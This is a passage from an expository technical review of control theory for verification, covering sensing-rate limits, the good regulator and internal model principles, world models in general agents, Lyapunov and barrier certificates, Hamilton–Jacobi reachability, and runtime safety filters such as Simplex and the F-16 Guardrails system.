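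A controller needs more information to perform well than to only keep the plant stable. Tanaka and colleagues show how to compute the least information it needs for a given level of performance when the plant is linear and has Gaussian disturbances. They also cite a proof that a binary code can come close to this minimum. For a plant with one state variable, the code needs less than 1.76 extra bits per step.

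These results mostly assume that a sensor has already measured the state and that the bottleneck is the channel to the controller. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the sensor is the bottleneck. They prove that the measurements must carry information about the unstable part of the state at a rate no lower than the sum of logarithms above. They also derive a computable upper limit on the rate of information from a sensor whose reading is some function of the state plus noise. If that limit is below the threshold, no estimator or controller can keep the plant's mean squared state bounded.

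A verifier can use this to reject a design without knowing anything about its controller, which might be an uninterpretable neural network. Approving a design is harder because Li and colleagues' guarantee of success assumes a plant without disturbances and may require a higher data rate when the remaining uncertainty does not follow a bell curve. A data rate above the threshold also cannot make up for weak actuators. If the robot can correct by at most one metre per step and has drifted 1.1 metres from the line, it will be at least 1.2 metres away after the next step, even if the controller knows exactly where it is.

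### Conant and Ashby's good regulator

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby moved from quantities of information to the structure of the regulator itself in their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In it, a regulator responds to the state of a system, possibly at random, and the state and response determine an outcome. A regulator is best if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome.

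If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and these lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common overall. All of a best regulator's responses to any one state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random has no benefit, so the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

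The proof shows less than the paper's title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise the more damaging objection that the mapping may assign the same response to every state. The spring that returns the dial to 0 is a perfect regulator of this kind, but nobody could learn anything from it about where the dial had been.

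The theorem therefore gives a verifier very little to inspect. If the regulator observes the state and the goal is low entropy, a search for the best regulator can ignore those that act randomly, but the theorem does not imply that the regulator can predict anything.

### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham studied linear controllers that completely cancel a class of disturbances, even if the plant differs slightly from its design. They proved that such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

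Cruise control makes a good example. The proportional controller described earlier always left the car slightly below the set speed, and a hill slowed it a little more. Suppose that the controller instead adjusts its previous throttle setting at each step:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.05\,(r - y_t).$$

Speed is still $y = 10u - 5w$, so the error $r - y_t$ halves at every step. A car travelling at 65 mph that meets a 1% grade drops to 60 mph, then recovers to 62.5, 63.75 and so on towards 65. The throttle rises from 6.5 degrees to 7 and stays there. If a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph, the error shrinks by 45% per step and still disappears.

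This controller works because it holds the throttle steady once the error is zero, which gives $u_{t+1} = u_t$. A steady gradient obeys the same kind of equation, $w_{t+1} = w_t$. The controller thus contains a copy of the very simple process that generates the disturbance. If the gradient rose and fell as a regular wave, the copy would have to be an oscillator with the same frequency. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that a simple on/off thermostat lacks even the model of a constant, so it cycles within a band of temperatures instead of settling at one.

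The principle has since become a family of results. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, break a general version into four assumptions:

1. The environment generates disturbances independently of the plant and controller, and the controller observes the plant's state.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and remains there.
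3. Once it is there, the controller runs by itself, without responding to the plant.
4. Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Under these assumptions, the controller's behaviour in the target states is a simplified copy of the environment's. Baltieri and colleagues consider the fourth assumption strong and hard to justify. Without it, the controller still models the environment, plant and controller combined. The third assumption excludes many useful controllers, such as those that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. It also excludes the thermostat, which switches the furnace in response to temperatures inside its permitted range.

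Where its assumptions hold, a verifier can use the internal model principle to find some faults by inspecting the controller, without a road test. For example, a linear cruise controller with no memory of past errors won't hold exactly the set speed on hills of different gradients. A controller that contains the right model can still be unstable, however. If the 0.05 in the equation above were 0.25, the controller would have the same memory, but the error would grow by half at each step as the car swung between too slow and too fast.

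### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo and colleagues recover the claim that every good regulator has a model by redefining what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. They call the agent a good regulator if some non-empty invariant set $V$ of combined agent and environment states contains only acceptable states.

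For each internal state $x$, an observer can collect the environment states that may accompany it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in V \,\}.$$

The observer can then treat $\psi(x)$ as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state compatible with the old belief and the reading. It may also include others, because their definition allows the agent to forget. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of an invariant set. If $x$ and $y$ are together in $V$, their successors must be too, so the next environment state is always in the agent's new belief.

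A thermostat has two internal states, furnace on and furnace off, and it can be in either state at any temperature from 64°F to 66°F. An observer would therefore attribute the same belief to it in both states, that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues call a model trivial when the beliefs do not depend on the agent's state. Their own example is a doorstop, which has only one state and can hold only one belief. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

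In this theory, the observer also chooses what to treat as the agent and what its goal is, and different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Because a model can be trivial, simple machines can regulate well without appearing to know anything. For the same reason, the theorem does not support Conant and Ashby's advice to designers always to start by building a model.

Beliefs of this kind give a verifier no independent evidence, because anyone who can derive them from $V$ has already proved that the agent keeps the system in acceptable states. But the equivalence also works in reverse, which may help with finding a proof. For a controller with memory, an engineer can list the environment states that ought to be possible for each memory state, then check that at least one list is non-empty, that every listed state is safe, and that every update from a listed state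 leads to a state listed for the new memory state. If the checks succeed, the lists together form an invariant set. Unlike the version of the internal model principle that Baltieri and colleagues analyse, this works when the controller observes only part of its environment, although the theorem covers only deterministic, discrete-time systems.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini tries to infer a model from what a regulator achieves. Ruffini measures success by the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a record of the plant's behaviour, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the record. A steady temperature has a shorter description than an erratic one. The regulator is good if the gap $\Delta = K_{\text{off}} - K_{\text{on}}$ is positive, where $K_{\text{off}}$ is the complexity of the record without the regulator and $K_{\text{on}}$ is the complexity with it.

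Ruffini treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as programs, with shorter programs more probable in advance. Let $M(W{:}R)$ be the number of bits that the two programs share, meaning the saving from describing them together. For any particular pair that could have produced the regulated record $x$, the probability satisfies

$$P(W, R \mid x) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R) - \Delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A pair that shares ten bits fewer than $\Delta$ thus has a limit about a thousand times lower than a pair that shares $\Delta$ bits. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator carries little information about the world.

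That conclusion does not follow, because the inequality limits the probability of only one pair at a time. For example, a door might bang irregularly in the wind until someone bolts it. Bolting the door makes the record of its movements much simpler, so $\Delta$ is large, but the bolt contains no information about the wind. Any particular sequence of gusts that needs 1,000 bits to describe is extremely improbable. But there are roughly $2^{1000}$ such sequences, and their combined probability can be substantial. The bolt would have kept the door still in all of them.

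$\Delta$ is also hard to measure in practice. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so Ruffini suggests comparing the sizes of the two records after ordinary file compression. These sizes are upper bounds on $K$, so their difference may be far from $\Delta$. A verifier could still use compression to measure how much steadier a regulator makes a plant, but would need other evidence about what the regulator contains.

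### World models in general agents

Richens and colleagues prove that agents that are good at a wide range of goals must have a world model. They define a world model as an approximation to the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Their result limits Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit representations because the world is its own best model. Thermostats are consistent with Brooks's view, but it cannot extend to these more general agents.

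The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. Its goals can be made up of sub-goals in a set order, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A goal may also offer alternatives. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's internal workings or training.

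The proof extracts the probabilities by asking the agent to choose. Suppose a warehouse robot succeeds in lifting a box with an unknown probability $P$ on each attempt. The questioner gives it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start with one action and then succeed in at most $k$ of 25 attempts to lift a box, or start with a different action and then succeed in more than $k$ of 25 attempts. The robot's first action commits it to one option, so the questioner learns its choice before it has lifted anything.

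A competent robot will normally bet on more than $k$ successes when $k$ is 0, but it has to bet on at most $k$ when $k$ is 25. The questioner raises $k$ until the robot changes its choice. A perfect robot switches at the median number of successes, which is close to $25P$, so dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of $P$. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a complete world model.

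For an imperfect agent, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each attempt uses two sub-goals and the opening action uses one, so 25 attempts correspond to $n = 51$. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is $\sqrt{0.5/45}$, or about 0.105. The actual error is smaller, because a robot that meets the assumption has to switch at $k = 12$ or $k = 13$, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

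For $N$ attempts, the formula equals the standard error from watching $N$ real attempts, $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, divided by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Questioning the robot thus gives roughly the precision of watching it make 25 attempts, without running them. This would be valuable where attempts are slow or dangerous.

Longer goals can make up for a less competent agent. At $\delta = 0.9$, the robot may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible robot, and goals then need 451 sub-goals to reach the limit of 0.105. An agent with even modest success at very long tasks must therefore encode accurate probabilities.

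The probabilities of rare events are much harder to recover. If $P$ is 0.001, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$ as before, the error bound is about 0.0067, more than six times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Guaranteeing an error no larger than a tenth of $P$ would require goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. This is a serious limitation for verification because safety cases often depend on rare failures.

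A verifier also has to know $\delta$. Measuring it requires comparing the agent's success rate with the best possible rate, which depends on the probabilities the verifier wants to find. If the verifier instead assumes that the agent is competent, but the agent has false expectations, the procedure will produce a plausible but wrong model with no sign of the error.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method can work outside the conditions of the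 proof. But these agents planned with explicit world models learned from their experience. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model that an agent is known to have, but does not test it on an agent trained without one.

The theorem does not apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that the size of any transition probability cannot be inferred from an agent's choices among one-step goals, even if those choices are perfect. Suppose a robot always pulls the left lever when it wants a door to open at once. The left lever might work 90% of the time and the right 80%, or 9% and 8%, or they might work equally well and the robot has to pick one. Such an agent needs to know at most which action is best. The theorem also excludes controllers with one fixed goal, such as thermostats, because the proof assumes an agent that can handle a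 family of goals.

The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The recovered probabilities also may not settle questions of cause and effect, because if two quantities change together within one step, the probabilities can be the same whichever one influences the other. A verifier who relied on these probabilities to predict the effects of modifying the plant could be wrong.

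Richens and colleagues also describe a variation that doesn't require knowing how competent the agent is in the real environment, but assumes that its choices are nearly the best ones given its own expectations. The verifier can then use the same questions to recover those expectations, whether or not they are true. If the warehouse robot's answers imply that it expects to lift 19 boxes out of 20, and the maintenance log records 14, the verifier has found a specific error in what the robot has learned.

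## Stability and safety as provable properties

A controller with a good model of its plant can still control it badly, so a verifier also has to prove properties of the closed loop. The two most common are stability, meaning the loop recovers from a disturbance, and safety, meaning it never enters a forbidden state. Engineers can prove each by finding a suitable function of the state and checking how it changes, without predicting the plant's whole future motion.

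### Lyapunov functions

Besides the definition based on bounded disturbances and bounded errors, engineers use one for a loop that is disturbed once and then left alone. An equilibrium is a state in which such a loop remains unless disturbed. It is stable if, for any chosen distance, the loop's state stays within that distance of the equilibrium whenever it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to the equilibrium over time.

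A load hanging from a parked crane illustrates the difficulty of proving this. If $\theta$ is the cable's angle from the vertical, $\omega$ the rate at which it changes, $\ell$ the cable's length, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $c$ a positive friction constant, then

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\omega = -\tfrac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta - c\,\omega,$$

where a dot means a rate of change. No elementary formula gives the angle at a later time. Aleksandr Lyapunov's doctoral dissertation of 1892 introduced a way round this problem, which, as *Constructive Lyapunov Functions via Topology-Preserving Neural Networks* (2025) explains, uses an energy-like function that decreases as the system moves. For the crane, the energy itself will do:

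$$V = \tfrac{g}{\ell}(1-\cos\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2.$$

This is zero when the load hangs still and positive for any other nearby state. Its rate of change follows from the equations of motion:

$$\dot V = \tfrac{g}{\ell}\,\omega\sin\theta + \omega\,\dot\omega = -c\,\omega^2.$$

Since $\dot V$ is never positive, the load never gains energy, which proves stability. For example, if the load starts at rest at 20°, it can never swing past 20° on either side. The energy stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when $\omega = 0$, but gravity pulls the load back, so the energy keeps falling until the load hangs still.

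A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere in some surrounding region, and never increasing along the system's motion. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, picture it as a bowl with nested contour lines that the state never crosses outwards. They note that the method's main weakness is that no universal method is known for finding the function. Classical theorems guarantee that one exists for a stable system but don't show how to write it down, and some stable systems with polynomial equations have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Failing to find a Lyapunov function therefore does not prove that a system is unstable.

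Fu and colleagues automated part of the search with a small language model. The model proposes terms, such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1e^{x_1}$, and a conventional optimiser chooses their coefficients. A separate procedure then checks the result, so a bad proposal normally only wastes time. With five minutes per system, the method found acceptable candidates for 92 of 109 examples from the control literature, compared with 68 for the next-best method. The checks combined formal methods with numerical tests, so accepted candidates were not always formally proved valid.

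### The braking car

Safety needs a different kind of function. Consider a car travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$, with maximum braking $a$. The car can't steer round the obstacle. Under full braking it stops after $v/a$ seconds, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2a)$. The distance left over is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If an obstacle is 45 m away, the margin is 5 m.

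If the obstacle is only 30 m away, a sensor that measures only distance would show 30 m of clear road, but $h$ is −10 m. Even if the car brakes fully at once, it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example of a vehicle approaching a wall and calls such states inevitable collision states.

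The acceptable states are those with $d \ge 0$, in which the car has not yet crashed. The safe set is smaller, containing only the states with $h \ge 0$, from which the car can still avoid crashing. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, regard the difference between these sets as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that violates no constraint now can make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car that accelerates towards a traffic jam may not hit anything at once, but moments later even full braking may be too late to prevent a crash.

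The gap exists because the brakes are limited. As $a$ grows, the stopping distance shrinks towards zero, and with infinitely strong brakes every collision-free state would be safe.

### Forward and control invariance

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that bad things never happen, from liveness properties, which require that good things eventually happen. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on computer programs and apply it to control. They treat asymptotic stability as a liveness property, because the state eventually reaches the equilibrium, and staying inside a set as a safety property.

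*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions that make this precise. A set is forward invariant, or just invariant, if the closed loop, with its controller already chosen, never leaves it, like the thermostat's range of temperatures. For a plant that still needs a controller, a set is control invariant if some available controller would make it forward invariant.

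To see the difference, suppose the car brakes at $b$, somewhere between 0 and $a$. Distance falls at the rate $v$ and speed at the rate $b$, so

$$\dot h = -v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right).$$

Under full braking, $h$ stays constant, so the set $h \ge 0$ is control invariant. It is not forward invariant for a car that coasts, because at 20 m/s coasting uses up the 5 m margin in a quarter of a second.

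The acceptable set $d \ge 0$ is not control invariant, because no controller can stop the car in time when it is 30 m away at 20 m/s. The safe set contains smaller control-invariant sets. One is the set of states in which the car has enough distance to stop by braking at 3 m/s², which requires a gap of 67 m at 20 m/s. Keeping the car in such a set may suit passengers who dislike hard braking.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo found a test for forward invariance that involves only a set's boundary. The set of states with $h \ge 0$ is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ wherever $h = 0$. The state changes continuously, so it cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. For the car, this means the controller can take any action while $h$ is positive, but must brake fully by the time $h$ reaches zero.

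The test also requires the slope of $h$ to be non-zero at the edge of the set. Suppose a point moves steadily left, with $\dot x = -1$, and the set is $x \ge 0$. If the set is described by $h = x^3$, then the slope of $h$ and $\dot h = -3x^2$ are both zero at the edge. The test appears to succeed, yet the point leaves the set. With $h = x$, the slope is 1 and $\dot h = -1$, so the test correctly fails.

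### Barrier certificates

Often a verifier does not need to know the whole safe set. It is enough to show that a particular closed loop, from its permitted starting states, never reaches a forbidden one. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, prove this with a function $B$ that meets three conditions:

1. $B$ is positive in every unsafe state.
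2. $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state.
3. $B$ never increases, whatever the disturbance.

A trajectory that starts at or below zero can then never become positive, and so can never be unsafe.

For example, take a car whose emergency system has already applied the brakes. It starts at least 45 m from the obstacle at no more than 20 m/s, and its braking varies unpredictably but never falls below 5 m/s² until it stops. Let $B = v^2/10 - d$, which is $-h$ for $a = 5$. If the car has passed through the obstacle's position, $d$ is negative and $B$ is positive. At the start, $B$ is at most $40 - 45 = -5$. While the car brakes at $b$,

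$$\dot B = v\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right) \le 0.$$

These three checks cover infinitely many starting states and braking histories without requiring a calculation of where the car might be at each moment.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also state a weaker version, which requires $B$ to be non-increasing only at points where $B = 0$. As printed, this version is wrong because it omits the condition on the slope. The point that moves left is a counterexample if it starts at $x = 1$, all negative positions are unsafe and $B = -x^3$. The version with the three conditions above is sound.

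The barrier certificate method also covers hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. Each mode of operation gets its own function, and extra conditions ensure that a switch cannot carry the system across the barrier. A later paper, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, extends the method to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

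Finding a certificate is generally hard, and so is checking a proposed one. If the equations are polynomials, a computer can look for a polynomial $B$ whose conditions can be checked by writing expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For instance, $x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ equals $(x-y)^2 + y^2$. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation required for the search grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But the search can fail even when the system is safe.

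Condition 3 suits a car that is already braking, but it would make a poor rule for designing a controller. Requiring that $h$ never fall would force a car to brake fully a kilometre from the obstacle. Ames and colleagues therefore define a control barrier function by the milder requirement that some available action always achieves

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin may then shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and safety filters enforce this rule during operation.

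Ames and colleagues also prove a converse. If some controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then any smooth $h$ that describes the set and has a non-zero slope at its edge meets the requirement on the set for some $\alpha$. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) extends this to unbounded sets by letting the permitted rate depend on the size of the state as well. Engineers who have a control-invariant set therefore more or less have the function they need to prove safety, whereas they may know an equilibrium and still lack a function to prove its stability. The difficulty in proving safety is finding a control-invariant set. Singletary and colleagues point out that finding one is especially hard when the actuators have limits, as real ones do.

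### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest such set by calculating how well the best possible controller could do. Let $m(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, negative if the system has failed. The value function is the best achievable worst margin over all future time:

$$J(x) = \max_{\text{controls}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ m(x(t)).$$

(Many papers use $V$ for both this function and the Lyapunov function, but the two are different.) For the car, $m$ is the distance $d$. The best strategy is full braking, and the distance is smallest when the car stops, so $J$ equals $h$.

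If $J(x) \ge 0$, some strategy keeps the margin from becoming negative. Every later state under that strategy also has $J \ge 0$, because the rest of the strategy still works from there. The states with $J \ge 0$ therefore form a control-invariant set. It is the largest control-invariant set of acceptable states, since a state with $J < 0$ leads to failure under every strategy. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) therefore calls $J$ the least conservative safety certificate.

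Disturbances turn the calculation into a game against an opponent who tries to minimize the margin. If the road surface can reduce the car's maximum braking from 5 m/s² to as little as 4 m/s², the opponent chooses 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a gap of 45 m has a value of −5 m. Derajić lets the opponent react instantly to the controller but not foresee its actions. This assumption is cautious because a guarantee against such an opponent also holds against a less informed one.

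Looking only a limited time ahead can make an unsafe state appear safe. A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s still has 12.5 m left after one second of full braking, so its value over that second is positive, but it crashes a second later.

Computers usually find $J$ by working on a grid of states. The first estimate $J_0$ is the present margin, and each pass looks one step further ahead:

$$J_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{ m(x),\ \max_{u} J_k(x') \Big\},$$

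where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under action $u$. Suppose a toy car moves along squares and can change its speed by at most one square per step before each move. It has been travelling at three squares per step and is two squares from a wall. The first estimate is 2. The car must move at least two squares next, so the second estimate is 0. It must then move at least one more, so the third is −1, and further passes change nothing. The computer repeats this for every combination of distance and speed.

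With 100 grid points for each state variable, every added variable multiplies the number of values by 100. Two variables need 10,000 values, and six need $10^{12}$, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. Derajić and *From Space to Time* (2025) both put the practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. A rigid drone has six variables for position and orientation alone, and its speeds add more.

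Derajić's alternative to the grid searches over extreme control actions and trains a neural network on the results. It handles systems with up to 13 state variables, but its output is only a candidate barrier function and may contain errors. Certificates can also avoid the grid, but they usually give a smaller safe set. Engineers must therefore often choose between an exact answer for a crude model and a cautious or unproven answer for a better one.

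### Stability without safety, and safety without stability

A stable system can be unsafe. Suppose a delivery robot's controller steers it to a parking spot according to

$$\ddot x = -0.04x - 0.16\dot x,$$

where $x$ is its distance from the spot in metres and time is in seconds. The function $V = 0.02x^2 + \dot x^2/2$ falls at the rate $0.16\dot x^2$, and the robot eventually settles at the spot from any start. However, if it starts at rest 20 m away, it overshoots by about 5 m before coming back. If a wall stands 3 m beyond the spot, the robot hits it. The proof of stability is correct, but the equation has no wall in it.

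The thermostat keeps the temperature within its range but never lets it settle, so it is safe without being stable. A robot vacuum cleaner that wanders around a room without hitting anything is also safe without being stable, and its owner would not want it to settle in one place.

Stability can still help to prove safety if a contour of the Lyapunov function fits inside the acceptable region. For the delivery robot, every state with $V \le 0.18$ is within 3 m of the parking spot. Because $V$ never rises, a robot that starts at rest within 3 m cannot reach the wall. This 3 m limit is much stricter than necessary, since the robot overshoots by only a quarter of its starting distance and could safely start at rest almost 12 m away. Ames and colleagues explain that the method is so strict because it makes the region inside every smaller contour invariant too, although safety requires only one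 invariant set.

Good performance does not prove that a system is safe. A robot arm that follows its planned path to the millimetre will still hit a person standing in that path. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), treats reaching a goal, following a path accurately and respecting constraints as separate things to measure.

### Missing harms and missing states

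These proofs cover only failures that somebody has encoded. The braking car's $h$ has no term for a lorry following too closely, so a controller can keep $h$ positive and still cause a rear-end crash. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot helping a child prepare food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl seems harmless, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. They note that constraints to rule out such failures are hard to list exhaustively by hand. The largest safe set for an incomplete list may contain states that any adult would recognise as dangerous.

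Other gaps come from the plant model. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 m ahead of a car moving at 20 m/s, $h$ jumps to −10 m without passing through zero. The braking proof assumed the obstacle was there from the start and $d$ changed only through the car's own motion. Derajić's robots have this problem whenever their sensors detect something new, because each detection changes the safe set.

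A model may also omit part of the machine. Suppose the brakes take half a second to respond. At 20 m/s, the car travels 10 m before it begins to slow down, so it needs 50 m to stop instead of 40 m. With a gap of 45 m, the formula gives a margin of 5 m, but the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A delay of a tenth of a second would add only 2 m, and the car would still stop in time.

*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives conditions under which a safety certificate for a simplified model carries over to the full system. The simplified model must satisfy the safety condition with some margin, and the omitted part, such as a robot arm's motors, must settle quickly by itself. An engineer applying the result must also know that the omitted part exists. The guarantee covers a smaller region than the original certificate, but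 that region grows as the omitted part gets faster.

Sensors cannot always measure the quantities in the formula. Gao and colleagues note that a camera image may show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. The car's maximum deceleration depends on the road's friction, so an engineer who cannot measure that friction has to assume a low value and accept longer gaps. If the road might allow only 2 m/s², the engineer has to leave 100 m for the car to stop from 20 m/s.

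## Safety filters that check and correct actions during operation

The braking proofs cover only a car that is already braking. For most of a journey the car is doing something else, and the person or software driving it may be impossible to verify. A safety filter sits between the driver and the car, checks each proposed action, and adjusts or replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. Engineers then have to prove only that the filter prevents failure, whatever the driver proposes.

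*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach as a near-term route to certifying controllers that are too complex for conventional verification. The safety proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. But they still need some confidence in the main controller, because a car with a perfect filter might avoid every crash and still fail to reach its destination if that controller is poor.

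### Monitors, backups and switches

A safety filter needs a monitor that measures how close the plant is to the edge of its safe set, a backup controller that can keep the plant inside that set, and an intervention rule that determines how much of the proposed action the filter allows.

In the Simplex architecture, the intervention rule is a switch. Suppose a filter for the braking car runs ten times a second. Each time, it predicts where the proposed action would leave the car a tenth of a second later. If the car could still stop from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter applies full braking. A car that starts in the safe set stays there whatever actions are proposed, because at each step it either moves to a state the filter has just checked or brakes fully, which keeps the margin $h$ constant.

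The ride may be unpleasant, though. A car coasting at 20 m/s with a 5 m margin loses 2 m of it between checks. The filter lets the car coast for two more steps and then brakes at the full 5 m/s² without warning.

A switch also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched filter hands it back as soon as the danger clears, which can cause chatter, a rapid switching between the two controllers that can wear out actuators. A latched filter keeps the backup in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. The standards organisation ASTM based its first run-time assurance standard for unmanned aircraft on Simplex designs. A second version allows other kinds of filter.

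### The barrier condition

A barrier-function filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It uses the condition on control barrier functions from the previous section, usually in its linear form:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a positive constant. Let $u$ be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, and let $a$ be its maximum braking. The margin changes at the rate $\dot h = -v(1 + u/a)$, so the condition becomes

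$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 20 m margin may coast but not accelerate. At a 5 m margin it must brake at no less than 3.75 m/s², and at zero margin it must brake at the full 5 m/s². If the filter holds the car exactly at the limit, the margin shrinks exponentially, from 5 m to 1.8 m in one second, and never goes negative.

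The filter picks the action closest to the driver's that satisfies the condition. With 5 m of margin, it brakes at 3.75 m/s² if the driver is coasting, but changes nothing if the driver is already braking at 4 m/s². For a plant with several actuators, finding the closest permitted action is usually a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter acts. At a 5 m margin, the driver could still coast with $\alpha = 4$, but the filter would have to brake harder soon afterwards. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the filter would already require braking at 4.7 m/s² at that margin.

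### Simulating the backup

These filters need a formula for the safe set. The car has a simple one, but engineers may be unable to find one for an aircraft. A backup-based filter instead simulates the backup controller from the plant's current state. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be invariant, the current state is safe. A parked car is in such a set, as is an aircraft circling in clear airspace.

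The filter runs one short simulation of a backup controller from the current state instead of a huge calculation over every possible state. This makes the safe set smaller, because the filter counts only states from which that particular backup works. If the backup can only brake, the filter treats a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop as unsafe, even if the car could easily swerve around it.

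At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that respects the limits and ends in the known invariant set, instead of relying on a fixed escape manoeuvre. The search can use an unverified method, even a neural network, provided that a reliable check follows. If the search finds no new sequence that passes the check, the plant can follow the last one that did.

### Guardrails on an F-16

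The most demanding flight tests in this literature used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight software. Singletary and colleagues worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to fit it with a backup-based filter called Guardrails. They believe these were the first tests of a barrier-function controller on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which was shorter. This one manoeuvre takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its altitude. The filter simulated the turn from the aircraft's current state and computed

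$$h_I = \min\Big\{ h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le t \le T} h(x_t) \Big\},$$

where $x_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ seconds of the turn. The function $h$ is the smallest margin to any of the limits in force, and $h_b$ is non-negative if the aircraft has completed the turn by time $T$. Completing the turn is a sufficient end condition for one straight boundary, since an aircraft flying away from it never reaches it. Inside a closed area, the aircraft would eventually meet another boundary, so the backup would have to end in something like a holding circle.

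Using this margin in a barrier-function filter would require calculating how each small change in the aircraft's present state alters the whole simulated turn. Guardrails avoids that calculation by blending the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

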